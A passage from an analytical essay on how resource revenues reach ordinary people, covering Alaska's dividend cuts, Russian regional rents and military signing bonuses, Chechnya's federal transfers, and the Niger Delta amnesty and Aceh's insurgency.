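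Jones and Marinescu also report a 2017 survey of Alaskans. Forty percent said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference in their lives over five years, and 20 percent said it had made none. Fifty-five percent thought the dividend had no effect on willingness to work, while 21 percent saw a positive effect and 16 percent a negative one. People may not be good judges of this, but their answers are consistent with the employment data.

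Long before that survey, in a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 percent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. Sarah Palin, a later governor, promised not to "take the peoples dividends or impose an income tax", and a governor could keep both promises as long as oil revenue covered the budget.

### The formula gives way

Oil prices fell by more than half after mid-2014, and Alaska began to spend far more than it took in. In 2016 the legislature passed the full $1.362 billion for dividends. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, leaving $695.65 million, and each recipient got $1,022. According to the Associated Press (2017), Walker said it was the hardest decision he had made as governor and that future dividends depended on it. Three quarters of Alaska's 60 legislators must vote to override a spending veto, so 16 can block an override. The legislature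 met that July and did not vote to override.

A sitting senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued. Their case rested on the 1976 amendment, which sends the fund's income to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should go to residents automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto. The state answered that the amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out.

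Alaska's supreme court ruled for the state in August 2017, saying it was not judging whether the dividend was good policy. It held that the amendment never exempted the fund's income from the ban on earmarking, so the dividend needs an appropriation every year, like any other spending, and a governor can cut it. The ruling left the formula in law but allowed politicians to ignore it. Wielechowski complained in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* that the governor "can ignore mandatory, statutory language" and that the legislature could do the same.

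State attorneys general suspected this weakness in the early 1980s, and legislators voted to approve the money every year after 1982 to be safe. The dividend therefore had no more legal protection during those 34 years than it has now. Politicians left it alone because they thought cutting it would ruin their careers and because the state had enough oil money to avoid doing so.

In 2018 the legislature went further and began using the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. It limited the yearly withdrawal to about 5 percent of the fund's average value, which helped protect the savings, but the state now paid for both dividends and agencies from the same withdrawal. The dividend became whatever remained after budget negotiations. Since then, its size has depended more on politics and oil prices than on the fund's earnings.

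| Year | Paid per person | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor vetoed about half |
| 2020 | $992 | Legislature set the amount |
| 2022 | $3,284 | High oil prices; includes about $650 for energy costs |
| 2023 | $1,312 | Legislature set the amount |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Includes $298 for energy costs |
| 2025 | $1,000 | The formula would have paid about $3,800 |
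| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 for energy costs |

The $1,000 Permanent Fund dividend paid in 2025 was the lowest ever after inflation, according to *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026). Even the $331 paid in 1984 bought slightly more. The payments for 2022 and 2023 are in the Juneau Empire's *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend*, and the latest is in the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

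Mike Dunleavy won Alaska's governorship in 2018 by promising full dividends under the old formula and repayment of the earlier dividend cuts. To pay for this without taxes, he proposed very large spending cuts the next year and vetoed about $130 million of the state university's funding. Many Alaskans were unwilling to give up the university for a full dividend. Students, teachers and many others protested, and opponents began a campaign to remove him from office. He restored much of the money, and the 2019 dividend came to $1,606, about half of what he had promised.

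### Who pays for a smaller dividend

The fund itself has done very well through all this. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts it at $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 for each resident. The $3.8 billion transfer made up about two thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely. That budget year's $1,000 dividend cost somewhat more than $600 million, and most of the rest of the transfer went to government.

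If the state had followed the formula in 2025, it would have paid each recipient $2,800 more, at a cost of around $1.7 billion. Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* that cutting dividends to fund government hurts middle- and lower-income families most. The arithmetic supports this. A family of four loses $11,200, which is 22 percent of a $50,000 income and about 2 percent of a $500,000 one. An income tax raising the same amount would take more from rich residents. It would also tax the many workers who fly in from other states for oil and fishing jobs, who lose nothing when the dividend is cut.

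Poor families also use the schools, clinics and police that the money pays for, so they do not lose the full $11,200. But of the ways to pay for these services, a smaller dividend is the hardest on the poor. It may also be the easiest choice for a legislature, because high earners would notice an income tax much more than a missing $2,800, and legislators can shrink a dividend without calling it a tax.

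A visible cut to the dividend may still have one of the political effects of a tax. Martínez thinks higher tax bills in Colombia made people watch their town governments more closely. Alaskans can compare what they received in October with what the formula would have given them, and the size of the dividend has dominated several election campaigns. They have much better information than the residents of Campos had about their town's oil money, but it draws attention more to the check than to how well the state spends the rest of its money.

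Alaska's dividend has survived largely because more than 600,000 of the state's roughly 740,000 people receive it. As in Colombia's royalty reform, their bargaining power comes from votes, and no legislature since 1982 has dared to pay nothing. But their votes did not protect the amount. No single cut took enough from any one family to bring down a legislature, and each time the people who wanted more for schools or other services could say where the money was going.

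### Schools and the 2026 budget

Alaska's schools have struggled over the past decade, even as the state has paid its dividend. State funding has not kept up with rising costs, and enrollment has fallen. A record 12 elementary and middle schools closed in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*). Dunleavy vetoed about $50 million of school funding in June 2025, when the state expected less oil revenue. Legislators restored the money in August by reaching the three-quarters majority needed to override the veto, which they had not reached for the dividend in 2016.

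The American war with Iran then pushed up oil prices, and the 2026 budget debate turned to how to use the windfall. In April the state House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend and nearly $158 million in one-time money for schools, according to News From The States' *Alaska House passes draft operating budget* (2026). The Senate's finance committee proposed a $1,000 dividend and a $150 energy payment. The two chambers settled on a $1,000 dividend, a $200 energy payment and $144 million for schools.

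Alaska's requirement of a three-quarters vote in each chamber to draw on its constitutional reserve helps explain that number. Sabbatini reports that the compromise left a surplus of about $40 million, so a simple majority could pass it. The House's extra $500 for each recipient would have cost at least $300 million, creating a deficit that the state would have had to cover from the reserve. With the chambers so evenly split, the larger dividend had little chance.

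The dividend is only weakly linked to the school closures. The one-time school money was worth about $230 per recipient, so the state could have taken it out of a $1,000 dividend. Legislators could also have taxed incomes. Districts had lost pupils to homeschooling and to families moving away, and Lisa Parady, head of the state's council of school administrators, told Smith that she could not say whether earlier funding would have kept the schools open. Closures in a shrinking district may be sensible. Uncertainty about funding did clearer harm, because districts have to hire teachers in spring and learned only at the end of August that another $115 million was coming.

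Representative Zack Fields, defending the House budget, presented school funding as a way to end a decade of people leaving Alaska. The state has little financial reason to keep them. When a family moves away, the state loses no income tax revenue and no longer has to pay for the family's schooling and dividends. The pressure to keep families has to come from elected officials such as Fields, and from employers and towns that need people.

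The legislature also set the order in which it would spend any oil revenue above the forecast. The $200 payments to residents came first, at nearly $128 million, followed by $115 million for schools, $15 million for a fuel loan program and whatever remained, about $341 million, for the state's savings. Enough oil money came in to cover them all. If the extra revenue had been only $200 million, residents would still have received their full $200, but schools would have received only about $72 million.

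## Russia: gas regions, Chechnya and the price of soldiers

Russians vote for their governors, but they have little chance of removing one whom the president wants to keep. Vladimir Putin abolished these elections in late 2004, and when they returned in 2012 the new rules let officials keep serious rivals off the ballot. Russians therefore have little of the voting power that protected Alaska's dividend, which makes the effects of other kinds of leverage easier to see.

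Oil may not be the main reason for this. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* (Treisman 2010) applied estimates from other countries to the rise in Russia's oil and gas income after 1998 and predicted a loss of only 0.6 to 2.8 points on a 21-point democracy scale. Oil and gas supplied about a third of the national budget in 2007, compared with more than 70 percent in Kuwait or Oman, so the government still had to tax people and firms.

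### Rents and regional politics

In Argentina, oil money and transfers helped the ruling party less where governors had to share them with mayors. Freinkman and Plekhanov (2009), in *Fiscal Decentralization in Rentier Regions*, studied which Russian governors share such money with towns. They argue that a governor whose budget depends on transfers or resource rents gains little from letting towns build up their own economies, and so keeps control of the spending. Their data from the late 1990s and early 2000s fit this argument, since regions with more transfers or resource rents left towns a smaller share of spending. But they compared regions with one another, so other lasting differences between the regions could explain the pattern.

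In *Factors determining intra-regional fiscal decentralization in Russia and the US*, Alexeev and Mamedov repeated the test on 72 regions from 2005 to 2013 and also compared each region with itself over time. Towns controlled about 32 percent of regional spending on average. A rise of one standard deviation in mining output per person lowered that share by just over one percentage point, and transfers had no clear effect. Putin's government appointed governors for most of those years, and Alexeev and Mamedov suspect that centralization and the decline of regional democracy had weakened the usual patterns.

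Libman (2010), *Resource Curse in Hybrid Regimes*, studied economic growth in 79 regions between 2000 and 2006. Experts had scored each region's democracy from 1 to 5 on ten features, such as fair elections and independent media. Oil and gas were associated with faster growth in regions with low total scores. The benefit shrank as the score rose and reached zero at around 35 out of 50. Libman argues that partial democracy lets more groups fight over the rents without the courts and rules that would restrain them. In Libman (2013), *Natural resources and sub-national economic performance*, the benefit appears only in undemocratic regions with an efficient and honest bureaucracy.

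This result is fragile, because it is no longer statistically significant if the sample includes Chukotka, a remote region whose governor at the time was the billionaire Roman Abramovich. Growth is also weak evidence of who benefits, since a region can grow quickly while its residents have poor clinics and no say in how it is run. Both studies left out Chechnya and the autonomous districts of Khanty-Mansi and Yamal, which are the clearest Russian cases of governments that do not need their residents' work.

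### The oil and gas districts

Khanty-Mansi, in western Siberia, has about 1.7 million people and produces around 40 percent of Russia's oil. Its northern neighbor Yamal has about half a million people and produces most of the country's gas. Wages in Yamal are close to double the national average, though high northern prices offset part of the difference. Yamal's government also spends far more per resident than most regions do.

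The districts keep only part of the rent. In the 2000s the federal government took over most of the tax on oil and gas extraction and left regions mainly with taxes on company profits, property and wages. According to *The drivers of regional growth in Russia*, changes in the oil price now have little economic impact on resource-rich regions, apparently because the tax system is centralized.

Companies fly in many of their workers for shifts of a month or so. Russian employers pay income tax to the region where the job is, even if the worker's family lives elsewhere. A driller from Bashkortostan who works in Yamal therefore brings revenue to Yamal, while Bashkortostan pays for his children's school. Unlike Alaska, Yamal collects income tax from its fly-in workers, so its budget gains more from a driller who commutes than from one who moves there with his family.

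Soviet planners wanted workers to settle in Khanty-Mansi and built apartments, schools and hospitals for them. The region's population grew from about 124,000 in 1959 to nearly 1.3 million in 1989. When Gazprom opened the giant Bovanenkovo field on the Yamal peninsula in 2012, it housed its crews in shift camps and built no town. A company that needs only a few thousand commuting workers has no reason to provide services for families, such as a maternity ward. But labor needs alone don't explain the change, because the newer fields are more remote and Soviet planners had other reasons to settle the north.

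The Nenets, an Indigenous people who herd reindeer across the gas fields, make up less than a tenth of Yamal's population. The gas industry needs their land much more than their work. Pipelines, roads and a railway cut across their pastures, and Russian law gives them no veto over drilling. In return, they receive benefits such as compensation, subsidies and free boarding schools. The district also has a political interest in showing that gas and herding can coexist.

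When a government loses little by neglecting people, the neglect can still endanger them. Yamal's authorities stopped vaccinating reindeer against anthrax in 2007, after decades without an outbreak. In the summer of 2016 the disease killed a 12-year-old boy and more than 2,000 reindeer. The government then sent in troops and doctors and vaccinated hundreds of thousands of animals, which it could easily have afforded to do earlier. Poorer governments make such mistakes too, so the episode is better evidence of inattention than of any policy against the Nenets.

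### Chechnya

Chechnya, a republic of about 1.5 million people in the Caucasus, fought two wars against Moscow after declaring independence in 1991. Putin ended the second by handing power to the Kadyrovs, a Chechen family that had changed sides. Ramzan Kadyrov became the republic's leader in 2007. In January 2022 he said that Chechnya could not survive "even a month" without federal money, Caucasian Knot reported.

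The budget figures support him. The geographer Natalia Zubarevich told Caucasian Knot that transfers supplied 121.6 billion of the 158.8 billion rubles in Chechnya's 2024 budget, or 77 percent. The Moscow Times' *Chechnya's Dependence on Federal Funding Hits New High* (2025) puts grants and subsidies at 95,000 rubles per resident, about double the national average.

Moscow also sends Chechnya money outside the regional budget. In 2024 it sent 215 billion rubles for pensions, 26 billion for health insurance and 150 billion for police and military forces. The last sum was four times what Chechnya raised itself. Pensions follow national rules, so a retired Chechen is entitled to one as a Russian citizen, with or without Kadyrov's approval. The security money is close to a pure case of the repression effect, since outsiders pay for nearly all of the forces that keep Kadyrov in power.

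That force has a long record of abuse. After an attack on Grozny, the capital, in December 2014, Kadyrov announced that the families of militants would lose their homes, and men burned down several of these homes. In 2017 Russian journalists reported that Chechen police were detaining and torturing men they thought were gay, and had killed some of them. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2023, after Russia had left its system, that state agents had tortured one of the detainees, Maxim Lapunov.

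Leaving Chechnya doesn't always protect people either. In January 2022 Chechen police seized Zarema Musaeva, the wife of a retired federal judge and mother of several Kadyrov critics, at her home in Nizhny Novgorod, far to the north, and drove her to Grozny. Elsewhere, national governments have limited what regional rulers can do. The Russian government should have restrained Kadyrov, but it had a use for him.

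Most of Chechnya's transfers probably reflect its poverty rather than an effort to buy peace. Dosh's *Four regions of the North Caucasus Federal District are among the leaders* puts transfers at 79 percent of spending in Tuva and 78 percent in Ingushetia, close to Chechnya's 78.8 percent, and neither Tuva nor Ingushetia fought a war of independence. The wars in Chechnya seem to have won Kadyrov wide discretion over the money and the police. This fits Eibl and Hertog's finding that separatist threats do not reliably bring ordinary people better services.

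### What the army pays

The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 left Russia urgently needing soldiers. In September Putin ordered a "partial mobilization", a compulsory call-up of 300,000 reservists, according to the military. It fell hardest on the regions with the highest poverty rates, according to The Moscow Times' *Poorer Russian Regions Conscripting More Soldiers, Investigation Says* (2022). Hundreds of thousands of Russians went abroad that autumn.

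Since then the government has recruited soldiers mostly by paying them to enlist. Meduza's *Russia's regions keep raising and slashing bonuses for signing up to fight* (2026) counted more than 350 increases in regional signing bonuses by late November 2026. At the start of 2024 no region offered more than a million rubles, but by the end of that year 40 did. In the table, the 2022 figure is Meduza's and covers only the half of the regions that paid a bonus. The other figures are from the economist Janis Kluge, who tracks more than 40 regional budgets.

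| | Average regional bonus (rubles) | Federal bonus (rubles) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the September 2022 call-up | 149,000 | none |
| December 2025 | 1.28 million | 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 1.47 million | 400,000 |
| December 2026 | 1.68 million | 400,000 |

Kluge estimates the number of recruits by dividing a region's spending on bonuses by the size of the bonus. A region that spends a billion rubles on bonuses of two million each, for example, has signed about 500 men. Kluge (2026), in *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high*, estimates 327,000 contracts so far that year, 12 percent fewer than a year earlier. Regional spending rose 28 percent over the same period, which implies that regions spent about 45 percent more per recruit.

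Bonuses rise because governors have to find the men. In Meduza's *Russia's military recruitment numbers remain steady* (2026), Kluge describes a system, never officially confirmed, in which Moscow gives each region a quota and holds the governor responsible for meeting it. Men may also enlist outside their home region, so the 20 to 25 regions with the highest bonuses set the effective price (Re: Russia, 2025). This is a rare case in which being able to go elsewhere gives poor people leverage over officials, because every governor is short of recruits.

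In April 2026 Yamal offered an enlistment bonus of 3.6 million rubles and Khanty-Mansi 3.55 million, among the highest on a list by Kluge that UNITED24 Media (2026) reprinted. Residents of these regions have well-paid alternatives, as Colombian coffee pickers do in a good year. The regions may also be recruiting men from poorer places to fill their quotas, as their companies do to fill shifts. Mari El, one of the poorest regions, offered 2.1 million in January. Kluge estimates that bonuses take 10 percent of its regional budget, comparable to spending on health or education, while the average elsewhere is 3 or 4 percent.

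These costs add to deficits that were already growing. The regions' combined deficit reached a record 1.48 trillion rubles in 2025, more than three times the 2024 figure, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *From trench to grave* (2026). Several regions cut their bonuses late that year and raised them again in January, when new budgets began. In autumn 2026 St. Petersburg cut its offer from up to 4.5 million rubles, including federal money, to 800,000. Kluge thinks some regions were short of money and others had met their targets. On December 4 the Defense Ministry proposed raising the federal bonus to 600,000 rubles, then withdrew the plan within hours, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Defense Ministry proposed bigger bonuses for new soldiers* (2026).

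The largest payments are the 10 to 15 million rubles owed to the family of a soldier who dies. Kluge estimates that around 20 percent of recruits die within a year, which implies an average of 2 to 3 million rubles per recruit in death payments from the first year alone, at least as much as the average signing bonus. Kluge doubts that most recruits weigh the danger properly.

### Who can refuse

The state doesn't pay large bonuses to everyone who fights. Prisoners have fought in large numbers, but they no longer qualify for signing bonuses. The men called up in 2022 received a federal payment of 195,000 rubles, a small fraction of what volunteers get now. The state seems to pay more when it needs soldiers and they are free to refuse.

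The Kremlin could take that freedom away with another call-up. Kluge expects that many men would then leave the country and that the government would have to close the border to them. The government pays the bonuses partly to avoid this, so men who would never enlist may be helping to raise the bonuses for those who do.

High payments for recruits also give people a reason to go after vulnerable men. Some regions reward anyone who brings in a recruit, and Kluge describes police officers collecting payments for men they send to the front. In Nizhny Tagil, an industrial city in the Urals, officials paid recruiters 400,000 rubles for each man who signed a contract. In September 2026 a prosecutor there asked them to stop, saying that criminal groups that included police and draft-office employees were trying to get the money. The officials answered that the payments helped them do their job.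 Dube and Vargas found that armed groups fought over Colombia's oil towns when the price of oil rose. In Russia the money comes from enlisting men who are in debt or in police cells, and someone else may collect some of it.

### Did the army's need enrich poor regions?

Poor regions have received money. Nearly a third of Tuva's people lived below the poverty line at the end of 2022. In 2023, deposits in the region's banks grew by about 45 percent, according to Meduza's *Russia saw a sharp rise in household bank deposits last year* (2024). Solanko (2024), in *Where do Russia's mobilized soldiers come from?*, found that deposits jumped in regions that had sent proportionally more men to the war. Before mid-2022, deposits in those regions had changed much as they had elsewhere. She attributes most of the jump to soldiers' pay and compensation to families.

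A rival explanation is that war spending raised incomes across Russia, including in poor places. The Russia Program's *The Economic Divide of War* describes how arms factories hired workers and other employers had to raise wages to keep theirs. Household savings across Russia more than doubled between 2021 and 2023. Bank of Finland Bulletin's *War economy boosts life satisfaction for ethnic Russians* links this to wage growth, high interest rates and worry about the future, none of which requires a shortage of soldiers.

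The general boom explains Russia's industrial cities better than it explains Tuva, which has hardly any arms industry. It also does not explain why deposits in Tuva suddenly diverged from the national trend in mid-2022. But Solanko's evidence is indirect. Russia publishes no regional figures on recruits or casualties, so she used deposits instead and could not trace payments from a soldier to a bank account.

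The bonuses are better evidence that need drives payment. Nobody gets one without signing, regions raise them when they fall behind on recruiting, and some cut them once they have enough men. *Millions for a Signature* (Kluge 2025) found in the budgets of 37 regions that higher bonuses bring in more recruits. The reverse seems to hold in Bashkortostan. By Kluge's figures, it paid about 1.2 million rubles per contract in the first eleven months of 2025 and 0.96 million in the same months of 2026, and signed 16 percent fewer men.

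Tuva was also poor for decades before the war, and Moscow was already paying for most of its government. Its families began receiving millions of rubles when the army needed their sons, and a general concern for poor regions does not easily explain that timing.

Families without a soldier may have gained little. Russia.Post reports that, unlike before, residents of the regions sending the most men have taken out more loans than other Russians because their living standards were worsening. This is consistent with Solanko's result if soldiers' families save while their neighbors borrow to cover rising prices.

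Regional welfare budgets have also shifted toward soldiers' families. The Kyiv Independent reports that in 2024 Stavropol, in southern Russia, spent 83 percent of its welfare budget on soldiers, veterans and their relatives, 4 percent on the unemployed and 2 percent on children in state care. The total budget may have grown enough that nobody's benefits fell. Recruits have leverage only over their own pay. That leverage does not help neighbors who are too old or ill to fight, and it lasts only while the army needs men more than it needs drones.

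## The Niger Delta and Aceh: regions able to stop production

Men the Russian army wants to recruit can refuse to enlist. Villagers beside an oilfield seldom have similar leverage, because the company can fly in its crews. But the oil leaves through pipes that cross their farms and creeks, and a few people with dynamite or a hacksaw can shut a pipe down. Armed groups attacked the oil and gas industry for years in Nigeria's Niger Delta and in the Indonesian province of Aceh, and both governments eventually paid for peace.

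Ordinary residents may not have gained much. Eibl and Hertog found that separatist movements did not consistently improve schools or health care. In Colombia, higher oil prices increased paramilitary violence in oil towns.

### How Nigeria shares its oil money

The Niger Delta, a swampy region on Nigeria's southern coast, is home to dozens of ethnic minorities, including the Ijaw and the Ogoni. Before independence, many of them feared domination by the three largest groups, the Hausa-Fulani, Yoruba and Igbo. According to Human Rights Watch, a British commission under Henry Willink looked into these fears in 1958. It rejected separate states for the minorities and recommended guaranteed rights, advisory councils and a federal board for the river districts.

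They had some financial protection from a rule called derivation, which requires the national government to return part of the revenue from a resource to the region that produced it. At independence in 1960 the share was 50 percent, and most of Nigeria's export income came from crops such as cocoa and groundnuts, which grew largely in the big groups' home regions. SweetCrude Reports calculates that from 1960 to 1965 the government earned the equivalent of 91.4 million naira from crude oil and returned half of it, 45.7 million.

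The share fell sharply as oil became the main source of revenue. The military government that fought the Biafran war of 1967 to 1970 said it needed the money to keep the country together. Later governments cut the share to 25 percent in 1977, 5 percent in 1981 and 1.5 percent in 1984. *Fiscal Allocation in Nigeria* puts the low point at 1 percent, in the 1990s. The 1999 constitution, which took effect as the army gave up power, set a minimum of 13 percent.

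Colombia's oil towns lost royalties because most voters lived elsewhere. In Nigeria, military governments that didn't answer to voters made most of the cuts, so the Delta's minorities were weak under both elected and military governments. Sharing oil money across the country is still reasonable in itself. Nigeria's statistics bureau found in 2019 that 88 percent of people in Sokoto, in the far northwest, were below the poverty line, against 6 percent in the oil-producing Delta State.

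SweetCrude Reports adds up Nigeria's oil earnings over the decades and finds that producing areas received 12.3 trillion naira out of 96.2 trillion, when half would have been 48.1 trillion. That is 12.8 percent, which makes the past look better than it was. Inflation has made each naira worth far less, so the total mostly reflects recent years, when the 13 percent rule applied, and barely reflects the 1980s, when producing areas received little.

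The 13 percent goes to state governments, and governors stole some of it. Police in London arrested Diepreye Alamieyeseigha, the governor of Bayelsa, in 2005, and he later pleaded guilty to corruption charges in Nigeria. A Nigerian court threw out the case against James Ibori, who governed Delta State until 2007, but a London court jailed him in 2012 for laundering money he had taken from the state. Upstream reported in 2017 that derivation should have brought Delta communities about $30 billion, but that much of it had been wasted by officials or taken by criminal gangs that stole oil.

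Bayelsa receives some of the largest oil payments per resident in Nigeria. In 2019 the statistics bureau classified 23 percent of the state's people as poor, based on household consumption. In 2022 it classified 89 percent as poor, the second-highest share of any state, based on measures such as schooling, health care, clean water and housing. The surveys also differ in other ways, but Bayelsa's people seem to have had some money and very few public goods.

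### The Ogoni protests

About half a million Ogoni live in a small area east of Port Harcourt, where Shell began pumping oil in 1958. In 1990 several of their leaders, including the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, founded the Movement for the Survival of the Ogoni People. They wanted political autonomy, a fair share of the oil money and an end to the pollution. In January 1993 around 300,000 people marched peacefully, by the organizers' count. Shell withdrew its staff that year, and the Ogoni wells stayed closed for more than three decades.

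The military government responded with a special task force that raided villages. In May 1994 a crowd killed four Ogoni chiefs who had fallen out with Saro-Wiwa. He was not at the scene, but the government blamed him. A military tribunal convicted him and eight others after a trial that foreign observers condemned, and the government hanged all nine on 10 November 1995. The Commonwealth suspended Nigeria's membership. Thirty years later, President Bola Tinubu pardoned the nine men.

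The Ogoni had stopped production on their land without arms, and more completely than any armed group did later. But their fields supplied only a few percent of Nigeria's oil, so the government had little to lose by using force. A national conference that met in 1994 and 1995 recommended the 13 percent minimum that entered the constitution four years later. The Ogoni may have helped win this for the wider region, though nobody can say how much they influenced it.

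The pollution remained. The United Nations Environment Programme examined more than 200 sites in Ogoniland and reported in 2011 that families in one community were drinking well water with benzene, which causes cancer, at over 900 times the World Health Organization's guideline. It estimated that a full cleanup could take 25 to 30 years. The government did not launch one until 2016. Conditions are similar elsewhere in the Delta. The Hudson Institute reports that repeated spills since 1956 have emptied the creeks of fish and ruined farmland in Otuabagi, a village beside Nigeria's first commercial oilfield.

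After two large oil spills in 2008, the people of Bodo, a fishing town in Ogoniland, sued Shell in London. In 2015 the company agreed to pay £55 million, with £35 million going to about 15,600 individuals, roughly £2,200 each, and the rest to the town. The residents got this money because an English court would hear the case. Neither their votes nor any stoppage of production had brought them anything like it from their own government.

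### The attacks and the amnesty

Armed groups took up the cause, or claimed to. The Nigerian government had about 300 oilfields and 5,000 kilometers of pipeline to protect. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Black Market Crude* describes militants, gangs and ethnic militias fighting over them from at least 2003. The best-known group was the Movement for the Emancipation of the Niger Delta, which appeared around the beginning of 2006. Its fighters kidnapped foreign oil workers, blew up pipelines and in 2008 attacked a platform about 120 kilometers offshore.

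At the low point in 2009, Nigeria was reportedly producing only about 700,000 barrels a day, less than a third of its capacity. Average annual production fell less, by perhaps a quarter between 2005 and 2009. Either decline was disastrous for a government that depended on oil revenue, and several military campaigns had failed to stop the attacks.

President Umaru Yar'Adua then offered an amnesty. According to E-International Relations, militants who turned themselves in between 6 August and 4 October 2009 would receive a pardon. The government also promised them training and a monthly allowance. About 20,000 people enrolled at first, almost all men, and later intakes brought the total to 30,000. The allowance settled at 65,000 naira a month, then a little over 400 dollars, compared with a national minimum wage of 18,000 naira in 2011.

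This was very cheap for the government. Paying 30,000 people 65,000 naira a month costs 23.4 billion naira a year, which was about 156 million dollars at 150 naira to the dollar. If the amnesty restored just 500,000 barrels a day, and a barrel sold for 70 dollars, the oil was worth 35 million dollars a day. Five days of it would have covered the stipends for a year. (Training and contracts added a good deal to the bill, and companies keep part of the oil's value.)

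Production did recover, to about 2.2 million barrels a day in 2012. But new deepwater fields such as Agbami and Akpo, which militants could hardly reach, came into production in 2008 and 2009, so the amnesty doesn't account for the whole rise. The evidence on violence is more direct. For *Delta boys*, Rexer and Hvinden (2020) collected data on where militant commanders operated, their alliances, their attacks and their black-market activity. After the deal, attacks on the oil industry fell sharply, but the trade in stolen oil kept growing.

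Rexer and Hvinden explain this with a bargaining model in which the two sides lack full information and can't fully commit to a deal. A government doesn't know exactly how much damage a commander can do, so it may offer too little. A commander who disarms can't be sure that the payments will continue, while stealing oil gives him an income that doesn't depend on the government keeping its promises. Schultze-Kraft (2018), in *Ending the Niger Delta's Oil Wars*, likewise credits the amnesty with ending the oil wars but calls the pact behind it unstable.

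The amnesty left out most of the people in whose name the militants had fought. A fisherman who had lost his catch to a spill but had never owned a gun got nothing, and neither did most women. A self-interested government has reason to design an amnesty this way. Suppose 30 armed men can reduce the government's revenue from a pipeline by 300 a year. Paying them 5 each would cost 150 and prevent the loss of 300. The government could instead spend the 150 on a clinic for the 1,000 villagers who live nearby. The villagers have a better claim to the money, but spending on the clinic would not protect the revenue unless the villagers could restrain the men.

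Even among fighters, commanders benefited most. They had a large say in who enrolled, and some received houses, cash or contracts. One senior militant complained to The Independent that his men's camp had no water or light and that they received a stipend of only 10,500 naira a month, well below the later rate. He said the government had also broken promises to him. *Paths to Peacebuilding*, a dissertation on the program's participants, found that the program had some success returning fighters to civilian life but warned that it was too disconnected from the region's wider development and could end in worse violence.

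The government took that risk in 2016, when President Muhammadu Buhari cut the program's budget. In January a court ordered the arrest of Government Ekpemupolo, a former commander known as Tompolo, on fraud charges. In February a new group, the Niger Delta Avengers, began bombing pipelines and export terminals. Tompolo denied any involvement. By May national output had fallen to about 1.4 million barrels a day, the lowest in two decades. The government restored the funding and opened talks, and the attacks died down. In 2017 Acting President Yemi Osinbajo promised that the amnesty program would continue.

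Too much happened at once to blame the attacks on the budget cut alone. Still, the episode suggests that the Delta's payments depend on a threat of attacks that never fully went away, and that the threat soon resurfaces when officials try to save money. The threat did more to preserve the program than the value of the stipend, which was still 65,000 naira in 2024, when Nigeria raised its minimum wage to 70,000.

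### Guards, trusts and a suspended governor

In September 2022 the national oil company gave Tantita Security Services, a firm linked to Tompolo, a contract to guard pipelines. Ibe, writing in the newspaper *Leadership*, puts the contract's reported value at about 4 billion naira a month, twice the cost of the stipends for 30,000 former militants. Tantita pays for guards and boats out of this, so its profit is unknown.

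The contract has probably helped. Nigeria's petroleum regulator estimated crude losses at about 9,600 barrels a day in the first seven months of 2025, the lowest in 16 years. But the military was also raiding illegal refineries, and the regulator's figures depend on how well companies measure their losses. In Legit.ng's *Pipeline Surveillance*, an activist calls for a review of the contract and says it has brought Delta people no direct benefit. Other groups want the government to keep it, and Ibe reports that one of them warned that ending it could undo the progress against theft. Both sides may be right, since men who know how to attack pipelines are well placed to protect them and would be dangerous to leave without an income.

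The contract was later renewed, according to Newstide247's *Tompolo's former teacher hails Tantita pipeline surveillance contract renewal*, and the firm was still at work in August 2026 (allAfrica's *Tantita* (2026)). In January 2026 an American company agreed to sell it three surveillance drones, according to the news site Advocate.ng. If drones can do much of the watching, the firm will eventually need fewer local guards, whose wages are the main way the contract's money reaches anyone besides the firm's owners.

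The Petroleum Industry Act of 2021 requires oil companies to pay 3 percent of their previous year's operating costs into trusts for the communities where they work. Community leaders had asked for 10 percent. The trusts fund projects such as clinics and water supply. If vandalism or unrest damages a company's property, the community forfeits the cost of repairs, so it could lose a year's money because its neighbors blew up a pipe. The rule gives villagers a reason to inform on saboteurs, but it also punishes many people who have no control over armed men. Because each company sets up the trust and appoints its board, residents depend on the company as well as the state.

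In 2025 the national government took control of an oil state when politics there threatened production. The governor of Rivers State, Siminalayi Fubara, was fighting for control with his predecessor, Nyesom Wike, who had become a federal minister. After an explosion on a major pipeline, President Tinubu declared a state of emergency on 18 March. He suspended the governor, the deputy governor and the elected legislature for six months and put a retired vice admiral in charge. Lawyers argued that the constitution gave him no power to remove elected officials, but Nigeria's parliament approved the emergency by voice vote. Fubara returned to office in September.

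Tinubu also cited the political deadlock, and critics thought he was helping Wike, so oil may have been partly a pretext. Either way, several million people lost their elected state government for half a year. The national government's power to intervene, which removed corrupt mayors in Colombia, worked against voters here. A region that can halt the country's income gets the national government's attention, but that attention can include soldiers and appointed administrators.

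### Aceh's war and its settlement

Aceh, at the northwestern tip of Sumatra, had a stronger sense of nationhood than the Delta. It had been an independent sultanate and had fought the Dutch for three decades. In 1976 the Free Aceh Movement (GAM) began an insurgency for independence. Aspinall (2018), in *Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project*, attributes the rebellion partly to President Suharto's centralized rule and partly to natural gas. Mobil, later ExxonMobil, developed gas fields in Aceh that were for a time the most productive in the world. The industry needed few local workers and did little to raise living standards. Rural people lost land and lived with the pollution, and many believed Jakarta was draining the province's wealth.

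The army responded with torture, disappearances and killings, especially from 1989 to 1994, and the abuse brought GAM new recruits. After Suharto fell in 1998, the rebels came to control much of the countryside. Fighting closed ExxonMobil's gas fields for about four months in 2001, and the government sent more troops to protect them. Disruption alone won Aceh little. In 2001 the national parliament passed an autonomy law that offered the province 70 percent of its oil and gas revenue for a period of years, but the war continued.

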